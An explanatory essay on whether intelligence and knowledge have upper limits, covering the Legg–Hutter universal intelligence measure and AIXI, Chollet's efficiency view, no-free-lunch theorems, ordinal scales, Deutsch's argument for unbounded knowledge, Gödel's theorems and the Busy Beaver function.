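# Whether intelligence and knowledge have a limit, and what that means for the goals of AI

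## What a limit on intelligence would mean

Researchers disagree about whether intelligence has a limit. Some expect machines to become far more intelligent than humans and see no natural limit that would prevent this. Others think intelligence has an optimum, or that beyond some point more of it brings little benefit.

Intelligence in this debate usually means an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that definition, and Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, used it to ask whether intelligence could grow without end. A ceiling is a level that nothing can exceed, whether or not anything can reach it. People who argue about the ceiling often have different questions in mind:

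1. Does a maximum exist at all?
2. If it exists, could any real system reach it?
3. Do returns diminish on the way up?
4. How far below the maximum do people and present AI systems stand?

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that most children find, so a maximum exists and people reach it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end and pick the best. No existing computer comes close to doing this, and Hutter doubts that all the matter in the universe would be enough to do it for the board game Go. In these games a maximum exists, but players can only approach it. Hutter grants that outside games the scale might have no upper end, though the formal measure he and Legg devised does have one.

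AI progress may also stop well short of any theoretical maximum. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists six kinds of ceiling. One is a limit on intelligence itself, since even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict some chaotic systems. Lower ceilings could come from the matter and energy within reach, the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks (the learning programs behind present AI), or gaps in the training data. Progress could stall earlier still because of a weakness in the system that began the process. So if AI progress stopped, that alone would not show that intelligence had reached its limit, because the cause might be only the limits of one type of chip.

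### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Returns diminish when each further unit of input adds less than the one before. This is different from reaching a ceiling, as two simple formulas show. Let x be the amount of some input, such as computing power, and let performance follow either log(x), the logarithm to base 10, or 1 − 1/x.

| x | log(x) | 1 − 1/x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.999 |
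| 1,000,000 | 6 | 0.999999 |

Both curves flatten. Each further point on the logarithmic curve requires ten times the input, but with enough input the curve passes any height. The other curve never passes 1. Increasing the input from a thousand units to a million adds three points on the logarithmic curve and less than a thousandth of a point on the other.

Even without a ceiling, high scores can be out of reach in practice. A score of 100 on the logarithmic curve would take an input of 10 to the power of 100, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. There can also be a lot of room for improvement below a ceiling. On the other curve, an input of x = 1.1 gives a score of about 0.09, which could still increase elevenfold.

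Whether measured intelligence has an upper limit also depends on the choice of scale. Hutter points out that if I is a chess program's strength on a scale that ends at 1, the formula 1/(1 − I) turns it into a number that can grow without bound. The formula converts the values in the last column of the table to 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000. He finds the original scale more natural for chess, because a program that scores 1 is hardly infinitely better than one that scores just below it. The unbounded scale is more useful in other settings. If 1 − 1/x is the share of steps that a machine gets right, the last two rows of the table correspond to one error in a thousand steps and one in a million. Over a task with a hundred thousand steps, a machine with the higher error rate would make about a hundred errors, while one with the lower rate would probably make none.

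Ord finds the same problem in Elo chess ratings. They are logarithms of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating an opponent, so steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in odds. Claims that returns to intelligence are diminishing therefore mean little until someone specifies the units.

Scientists have looked for both effects in brains. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin doubted that brain function has a hard limit, as speed does in physics. He thought diminishing returns were more likely. For example, the article says that doubling the width of a nerve fibre doubles its energy use but makes signals travel only about 40% faster. Brains could keep using more energy for smaller gains, up to a point. However, this argument is about neurons, and machines don't have to be built from them.

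### Where people and present AI stand

Whether a limit on intelligence matters in practice depends on how far below it humans are. Hutter considers the possibility that people already achieve their goals about as well as anything could, and writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either." He sees no good argument that humans are near the limit.

The AI researcher François Chollet places them much closer. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Towell explains this ratio as how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. Chollet compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than building a tower higher, since at some point the ball is round enough that further polishing hardly matters. He counts speed and memory separately from intelligence.

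One piece of Towell's evidence for this view is out of date. People score about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test this kind of intelligence, and AI systems used to score far lower. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the first version of the test. That result doesn't refute Chollet's claim, because AI models learn from far more data than any person does, so a high score doesn't show how good their conversion ratio is.

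Towell's own objection is that a notebook lets a person store more but not consider more things together. Someone who writes down 500 variables still has to relate them a few at a time. He cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from the interactions of all their parts, something human experts had failed to do for decades. This is good evidence that machines can do intellectual work that people with tools cannot. It is weaker evidence against Chollet's narrow claim, since AlphaFold could outperform people at this task without learning more efficiently than they do.

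In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a team largely from Google DeepMind, judge it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems working together are counted. They cite advantages that grow as computers improve: a program can run faster and hold more in memory, and its owner can copy it along with everything it has learned. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also accepts that plateaus and bottlenecks exist but denies that they must lie close to the human range. It compares the possible gap above people with the gap between people and chimpanzees, which shows how much a difference in intelligence can matter but not how much room remains above people.

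There may also be no single distance between an AI and the limit of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI advances along a single line, towards people and then past them. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. On that view, a machine could be near the limit at one task and far worse than a child at another, and an average would not show how well it does either task.

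### Intelligence, knowledge, speed and resources

Two neighbours each try to mend a washing machine of the same model. One has repaired dozens of them, so she recognises the noise of a worn pump and needs only ten minutes and little thought. The other has never opened a washing machine, and he spends the whole afternoon working out which part has failed from the noise, the water on the floor and a diagram. She has more knowledge, but he may be more intelligent. If he thought twice as fast, he would reach the same diagnosis by the same reasoning, only sooner. If the shop has no pumps in stock, neither of them can finish the repair, because they lack a resource.

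Capability, meaning what someone can bring about, depends on intelligence, knowledge, resources and time, so it could keep growing even if intelligence reached a limit. Hutter remarks that if intelligence has an upper bound, minds that have reached it can still differ in their speed and in the information available to them. A million such minds with laboratories could do things that one of them in an empty room could not. Conversely, a brilliant planner with no money, no tools and only a day to work may achieve very little.

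Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. If an agent and everything around it speed up together, nothing changes from the agent's point of view. But if only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between events, and its decisions may improve. A chess program, for example, generally plays better with an hour for a move than with a second. Hutter also concludes that extra computation helps only if the method of deciding uses it well.

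### Agents, rewards and what a machine can compute

Arguments about the limits of AI use a few technical terms. An agent is anything that observes and acts, and its environment is whatever it observes and acts upon. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent. A reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that an agent can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. A reward reaches the agent as a signal, whereas a utility function ranks the outcomes themselves, including those the agent never receives any signal about.

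An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps. A problem is computable if some algorithm always produces the answer after a finite number of steps, and uncomputable otherwise. The best-known uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A computable problem can still take too long to solve in practice. For example, a short program could in principle play perfect chess, but it would take longer than a human lifetime to choose its first move. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, scores highest on his and Legg's measure, but it is uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues describe it as the upper end of a scale, which real machines can approach but never reach.

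These distinctions matter for AI goals because people write a goal with what they know at the time, and the system pursues it later with whatever knowledge and capability it has by then. A city official in 1850 might have set out to rid the streets of miasma, the bad air that many doctors blamed for cholera. An assistant who later learned that bacteria cause cholera would have had to decide whether the goal was clean air, healthy people, or nothing at all. A careful writer can foresee most such problems if knowledge and capability have little room to grow, but if they have a lot of room, the writer has to allow for discoveries nobody has made and methods nobody has thought of. Diminishing returns do not remove the difficulty, because a system that tries to maximize something may keep using resources for ever smaller gains.

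### From Good's machine to the present dispute

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The most quoted statement of this idea is by the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

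Good's argument can work even if intelligence has a limit, but that limit must be above the human level, and each machine must be able to find the next improvement. Good also thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in a collection on organism.earth), but no one did.

The idea spread slowly. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published what Hutter calls the first comprehensive treatment of the subject in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers listed limits on intelligence and diminishing returns as separate obstacles. Two years later, Hutter complained in his own paper that writers on the explosion had not made clear what was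 supposed to explode.

Chollet argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was impossible. Within weeks, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). It disputes his particular arguments but does not attempt the whole case for an explosion. They also disagreed about what intelligence is. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that AI researchers could not make deliberate progress until they could define and evaluate intelligence in a way that let them compare systems with each other and with people.

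In July 2026 Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Riemer and Peter (2026), of the University of Sydney, replied in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that he was wrong. Whether he was depends largely on the definition. Hutter's strict definition is an infinite change in a finite time, but many people now use the word for any very rapid rise in what AI can do. Ord, who works on the mathematics of the strict version, is not sure that anyone in the field believes AI capability will become infinite. He expects something to stop the growth first, and the six limits he lists could do so at very different levels of capability.

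## Whether measures of intelligence have a maximum

The best-known formal measure of intelligence has a maximum, mainly because its inventors chose a scoring method that guarantees one. Another measure has no highest-scoring agent.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their definition of intelligence into a formula. It adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer program can describe, and it counts simple environments more than complicated ones:

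Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment. It fixes how likely each observation and reward is, given what the agent has done.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
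- Σ means that one adds up the results for all computable environments whose rewards never total more than 1.
- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it, while no short program can print a typical random string of the same length. The formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it.

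The score can't exceed 1, because V is never more than 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. V is capped by the limit on total reward. The sum of the weights is capped because Legg and Hutter use a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, which limits how many short programs there can be. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) adds that every agent scores strictly between 0 and 1, because one environment always gives the full reward and another never gives any, whatever the agent does.

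Because total reward is limited, the formula also needs no separate setting for how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent soon earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 a round and then earns 1 every time. After 100 rounds their totals are 90 and 36, but the explorer overtakes after round 640. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count, and each environment determines this by how it spreads its limited total reward over time.

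Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. On an intelligence test, for example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. Someone who answered 58 would be marked wrong, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the effort to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

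To see how the formula works, suppose only three environments exist. The first rewards the agent for pressing the same button every time, the second rewards it for alternating between two buttons, and the third is a board game. Real programs would be much longer than these.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
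| Alternating buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Board game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The specialist scores 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.2, and the generalist scores 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.675. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Deep Blue plays chess very well, but chess has a tiny weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

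Full reward in all three environments would give a score of 0.875, but this may be impossible, because an agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in. Suppose the first button press determined all the reward, and only the left button earned reward in the first environment and only the right button did in the second. The best agent would press left, since the first environment has more weight, and could score at most 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625.

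### Why AIXI has the highest score and nobody can build it

AIXI makes the same kind of choice with infinitely many possible environments. It starts with all of them, weighted by simplicity. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that made the observation likely. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. By definition, no agent can have a higher Υ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a version of this result unsurprising, because the measure and the ideal agent use the same weighted average.

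An agent with the highest average score can still fail in some environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Each "Yes" wins the note until the thirteenth, when "Yes" gets the player shot. An intelligent player would have learned to say "Yes" by then, while a less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "No" and survive. AIXI would also lose to luckier agents in some environments.

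Nobody can build AIXI because no algorithm can compute K for every environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and no algorithm can always tell which ones, a limit known as the halting problem. Even if K were known, working through all possible futures would take far too much computation.

However, Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. A program could store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and do anything afterwards. If later rewards count for little, as they do in their version of the measure, the program would score almost as well as AIXI. But this method is impractical. With only ten possible observations at each step, a table for 100 steps would need about 10 to the power of 100 entries, and someone would first have to know what AIXI would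 do.

The formula is also hard to use as a test because its true value can only be approximated (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*). Legg and Hutter didn't know where humans would rank on their scale. Because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses, they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs.

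### Hutter's argument from games

In Hutter's tic-tac-toe example, a maximum rules out an intelligence explosion, because faster computers can't improve a program that already plays perfectly. In chess, though, programs could keep improving.

Hutter imagined a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily and approaches 1, or perfect play, within a finite time. On his rescaled measure, 1/(1 − I), its score goes to infinity in that time. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, but Hutter thought it probably would not involve a real explosion of intelligence, since the program would only have gone from very good chess to perfect chess.

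Hutter concluded that, outside games, the maximum of Υ might prevent an intelligence explosion, though he saw a way one could still happen. Among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage in Υ might decide which of them survives or gains power, just as a split second can decide a race. He admitted that the analogy was weak.

The weights make his point stronger. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the simpler ones. Two agents could have nearly the same Υ even if one were far better at every complicated task. The maximum of Υ therefore barely limits how much better than people a machine could be at science or engineering.

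### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The formal definition uses the language of a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translation program can convert one language into the other. This change is harmless for many purposes, but the formula uses K to set weights, and a difference of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million.

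The ranking in the table above would reverse if the board game had the one-bit program and the same-button environment had the three-bit program. The specialist would then score 0.5375 and the generalist 0.4125.

Leike and Hutter constructed a reference machine that gives very high weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows some arbitrary rule, such as doing nothing, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks the rule. An AIXI that uses this machine obeys the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Its score on an ordinary machine can be close to the lowest possible. Conversely, for any computable agent, some reference machine puts its score close to the maximum, even if the agent does nothing. Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective".

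Legg and Hutter had recognised in 2007 that the ranking could change. They suggested using only simple reference machines and expected that the choice would then make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural. But simplicity must itself be measured on some machine, and the choice of that machine is also arbitrary. Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine in 2010 but failed.

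Υ has a maximum whichever machine one chooses, but these results show that how close an agent comes to it depends on the machine. Saying that humans have 90% of the maximum Υ, for example, would mean nothing without naming the machine.

### Chollet's optimum

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains skill at new tasks, given its experience and its priors (the knowledge built into it). Ord summarises this as capability per unit of input. Chollet's March 2026 remark about the rounder ball was about this ratio.

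The ratio could have an optimum. Suppose, for example, that any record of fewer than 50 hands of a card game fits several different sets of rules, so nobody could be sure which set is right. A person who works out the rules after 100 hands is already halfway to the best possible efficiency, because no machine with the same priors could learn them reliably from fewer than 50. A program that needs 10,000 hands is much less intelligent in this sense, even if it ends up playing better.

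Theory supports the idea that learning has an ideal form. AIXI extends an idealised predictor that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Leike and Hutter explain that when this predictor guesses each next bit of a computable sequence, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence. But this doesn't show that people learn nearly as well as the ideal predictor. Nobody knows how to state the bound for learning a language or a trade, and it would be hard to tell how much of a person's skill comes from priors that evolution supplied.

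Legg and Hutter had already objected to definitions that judge intelligence by the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they wrote, nobody would take its smaller brain as a reason to call it more intelligent than the human. They treat computational efficiency as a desirable property separate from intelligence, although their measure, Υ, gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from data.

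A limit on the ratio also does not imply a limit on total skill. Even if Chollet is right that people are close to the optimum in his sense, machines could still become far more capable than people by learning from more data or doing more computation.

### No free lunch

The computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready proved "no free lunch" theorems about search and optimisation. If all possible problems count equally, an algorithm that does better than another on one class of problems must do worse on the rest.

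A program sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and guesses the third. If it always repeats the second bit, it is right for four of the eight possible sequences: 000, 011, 100 and 111. If it always guesses the opposite, it is right for the other four. Any other fixed rule is also right for exactly four, so no rule is better than any other across all eight.

Critics of superintelligence have drawn on this result. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, that these are not infinite, and that neither people nor AIs have general-purpose minds. The theorems seem to explain why, since adapting a mind to some problems would make it worse at others. Similarly, evolution has produced no animal that withstands heat like the bacteria around deep-sea vents and also hunts like an orca. On this view, many kinds of intelligence will always exist, each good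 in its own niche, and no single system will surpass them all.

But the theorems depend on every problem counting equally, and the real world has structure. Suppose that 000 and 111 each turn up 40% of the time and the other six sequences share the remaining 20% equally. The rule that repeats the second bit is now right about 87% of the time, and the opposite rule about 13%. Weather, language and the motion of planets also have patterns, and an agent that learns them will do better than one that doesn't. The weights in Υ are unequal too, which is why AIXI can have the highest average.

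Design still involves trade-offs, but we can infer little from this about how close humans are to the limits of what is possible. A mind far below those limits could improve at many things at once, whereas a mind at the limits could improve at one thing only by becoming worse at another. Humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and no theorem prevents this. Software can also hold several specialised programs and switch between them, while an organism can't become a different species when its environment changes. Present language models already write code, translate and solve mathematical problems with a single set of learned parameters. Trade-offs are a reason to doubt that one system could be the best possible at everything, but a system could outperform people without meeting that standard.

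### Alexander's infinite scale

A measure of intelligence doesn't have to use ordinary numbers. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) uses ordinals, which are numbers for positions in an order. Ordinals continue past the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on comes ω (omega), then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω·2.

Computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints that program stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. A loop that prints all of these programs, one after another for ever, stands for ω. In general, if everything a program prints stands for an ordinal, the program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of them.

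Alexander's agents have no environment to act in. He imagines each one alone in an empty room, listing theorems for eternity. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal at least as large as every ordinal for which it knows a program. Alexander argues that naming larger ordinals requires pattern-matching, creativity and generalisation. Someone can go from ω to ω + 1 and ω + 2 by repeating a step, but to get beyond the whole series, they have to notice the pattern and write a new kind of loop. He conjectures that each such leap requires more intelligence than the last.

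No computable agent can be at the top of this scale. For any truthful agent, one can write a program that prints every ordinal program the agent ever lists. This new program represents an ordinal greater than any of those. An agent designed to know about the new program and a few steps beyond it then ranks higher than the first agent. All computable agents remain below the first ordinal that no program represents.

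Alexander concludes that such a scale counts against an intelligence explosion. He proved that if agent A knows the program of agent B, and also knows that B is truthful, then A is more intelligent than B. Much as before, this is because A can write a program that prints all of B's ordinal programs, and A knows that this program represents an ordinal greater than any of B's. If A is an AI that designs B, it knows B's program, so if it also knows that B is truthful, B must be less intelligent than A. Since ordinals can't decrease for ever, a chain of machines must end if each one knows the next one's program and knows that the next one is truthful.

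The argument has a gap, because a designer might build a more intelligent successor without knowing that it is truthful. Similarly, engineers who train a neural network have every number in the program but can't prove that its outputs are true. Alexander's agents also make no observations, but a real successor could learn things from the world that its designer never knew. His theorem is stronger evidence against a machine fully verifying a more intelligent successor than against it building one.

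Alexander's scale also allows a master agent to design better and better assistants forever while keeping all of them less intelligent than itself. The assistants might reach levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the master above them all at ω. On an ordinary numerical scale, assistants that each scored at least one point higher than the last would eventually pass any master.

### How the scale changes the shape of progress

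Even when people agree on which of two systems is more intelligent, they may disagree about how fast intelligence is growing. In Ord's example of Elo ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold every four years. Ord thinks it is unclear whether to call this progress linear or exponential.

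A quantity's logarithm grows without limit whenever the quantity does, so switching from odds to Elo can't create or remove a maximum. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. In his equations of self-improvement, if growth reaches infinity in a finite time on one measure, it also does on any similar measure.

Accuracy and mean time between failures are not similar in this sense. If every task takes an hour, a system that is right 99% of the time fails about once in 100 hours. At 100% it never fails, so the mean time between failures is infinite. The formula is the same 1/(1 − I) that Hutter applied to chess. Ord compares this infinity to one that appeared at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity in his equations came from the choice of coordinates.

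The time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, has a similar property. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, however long they were. The system might still be less creative than a person or need far more examples to learn something new, and another AI might solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

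## Whether knowledge can run out

A mind with the highest possible intelligence could still have a lot to learn. AIXI, for example, has the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but it starts without knowing which environment it is in. Mathematicians have proved that no fixed method can answer every question, but nobody has proved that important questions will always remain, and the relevant physics is unsettled.

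### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that knowledge can grow without end. He means explanatory knowledge, or accounts of why things are as they are, which people can criticise and improve. A table of tide times is not knowledge of this kind, but the theory that the Moon's gravity raises the tides is. His argument has three main premises:

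1. Knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism.
2. Any physical change that the laws of nature allow is achievable, given the right knowledge.
3. Every solution brings new problems.

The premise about conjecture concerns the source of knowledge, which Deutsch says "comes from within" in a passage in Goodreads' *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes*. Knowledge begins as a guess, which people correct through repeated criticism, partly by comparing it with evidence. A guess can go beyond anything anyone has seen. For example, astronomers explain starlight by nuclear reactions deep inside stars, where nobody has been. If people could only collect knowledge from observations, they might run out of new knowledge once they had nothing new to observe.

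The premise about physical change is that every conceivable change is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge", in the words Eliason quotes in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*. A perpetual-motion machine is impossible. A cheap fusion reactor apparently isn't, so people lack one only because they don't yet know how to build it. Deutsch reasons that if some change were impossible no matter what anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature, and a law forbidding the change would explain it.

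One objection is that this is a tautology, since it seems to say only that people can solve a problem if they know how. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* replies that Deutsch is claiming that the laws of physics are the only barriers. This leaves open whether anyone will find the knowledge, or how long it would take. It also doesn't make knowledge unbounded. If only finitely many useful changes were physically possible, people could in principle learn to make all of them and then stop.

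The conclusion therefore depends on new problems continuing to appear. Deutsch writes that explanatory knowledge will never be perfect, in a line included in Sivers's notes on *The Beginning of Infinity*. History gives this some support. Newton explained the orbits of the planets but not how gravity acts across empty space. Einstein explained that, but his theory left physicists with the problem of reconciling it with quantum mechanics. Three centuries of this pattern are good evidence that progress can last a long time, but weaker evidence that it can last forever.

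### Rescher on how answers generate questions

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher gave a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Building on Immanuel Kant's remark that every answer drawn from experience raises a new question, Rescher argued that questions rest on presuppositions and that new knowledge supplies new presuppositions. In 1850 nobody could ask how long half of a sample of radium takes to decay, because nobody knew that radium existed or that atoms decay. Once physicists had the answer, about 1,600 years, they could ask why other elements decay at different rates.

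New knowledge also removes questions. Chemists no longer ask how much phlogiston weighs, because they no longer believe that burning things release a substance of that name. Rescher therefore rejected the idea that scientists are working through a fixed list of questions.

His account explains where new questions come from, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be worth answering. Asking "Why?" after every answer, as a child might, also produces new questions indefinitely.

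### Gödel's theorem

Mathematicians can prove that their subject has no end. Their proofs start from axioms, which are statements they assume to be true. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any list of axioms that a computer program could print, that never leads to a contradiction, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For any such list, some true statement about whole numbers cannot be proved from the axioms.

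Gödel found a way to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He used it to write a statement that amounts to "These axioms do not prove this statement." If the axioms prove only truths, they can't prove this statement, because it would then be false. Since they don't prove it, it is true. Mathematicians can add it as a new axiom, but the longer list of axioms will have an unprovable truth of its own, and so will every list after it.

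The Indian Express article *Gödel and the logical limits of AI* raises the possibility that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what AI can do. The theorem limits any program that sticks to one list of axioms, but it also limits a mathematician who does the same. An AI could adopt new axioms, although it would have no infallible way of choosing them.

### The Busy Beaver function

The Busy Beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how soon such limits appear. It concerns Turing machines, very simple imaginary computers with an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is in one of a fixed number of states. Its state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

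Aaronson, in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, a 2020 survey, gives an example with two states:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Halt |

The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros. It writes a 1 and moves right, then writes another 1 and moves left. Back on the first 1, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves left again. It writes a 1 and moves left, then writes another 1 and moves right. It then reads a 1 in state B and halts on its sixth step. Of the 6,561 possible two-state machines, some run forever and the rest halt within six steps, so the Busy Beaver value for two states is 6.

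| Number of states | Most steps before halting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | Unknown |

Every Busy Beaver value exists, because there are only finitely many machines with a given number of states. But no program can compute them all, because such a program would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. For example, a five-state machine that is still running after 47,176,870 steps will never halt, and the same test would work for any number of states if its value were known. A program that gave only an upper limit for each value would also solve the halting problem, so no such program exists either.

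### How amateurs found the fifth value

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine with the longest run in 1989, but couldn't prove that it was the longest. The computer scientist Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, 2025). In 2022 Tristan Stérin started an online project, the Busy Beaver Challenge, to try. Most of the team were amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Turing machines* (2025).

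There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. The team needed to examine only 181,385,789 of them, because the rest behave the same way as these or differ only in rules they never use. Halting machines were easy, since a computer could run them to the end. For the others, contributors wrote programs that try to prove that a machine never halts. Most of these programs look for a set of situations that the machine can't leave and in which it never halts.

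These programs failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps. In spring 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. Volunteers finished translating it for another checker, Lean, in July 2026, and one of them used the AI model Claude for most of the translation (dates from BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR*, 2026).

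Brady's prediction failed, and so did one by Radó, who wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Brady himself later solved that case. These failures support Deutsch's suspicion of claims that a particular problem is beyond human reach.

The six-state case is much harder. A tower of four 2s, 2^(2^(2^2)), equals 65,536. One known six-state machine halts after more steps than a tower of 2s whose height is a tower of 65,536 2s. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) reports that 1,094 six-state machines were still undecided in August 2026. It also describes an AI system that proved that eleven of them halt only if a process similar to the Collatz problem reaches a certain point. The Collatz problem asks whether every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Nobody has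 proved that every number does.

### A machine that set theory cannot settle

The axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, are enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. One can build a Turing machine that goes through every possible proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, the machine will run forever. But ZF can't prove that the machine will run forever, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which a consistent system of this kind can't do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

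The first machine of this kind, which Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built in 2016, had 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a series of smaller ones, including four from October 2026. The smallest, which Vladimir Reshetnikov announced on 21 October, has 215 states. ZF therefore can't determine the Busy Beaver value for 215 states or any larger number. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF already fails by 20 states, and in 2025, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, he considered 7, 8 or 9 as the point where it fails.

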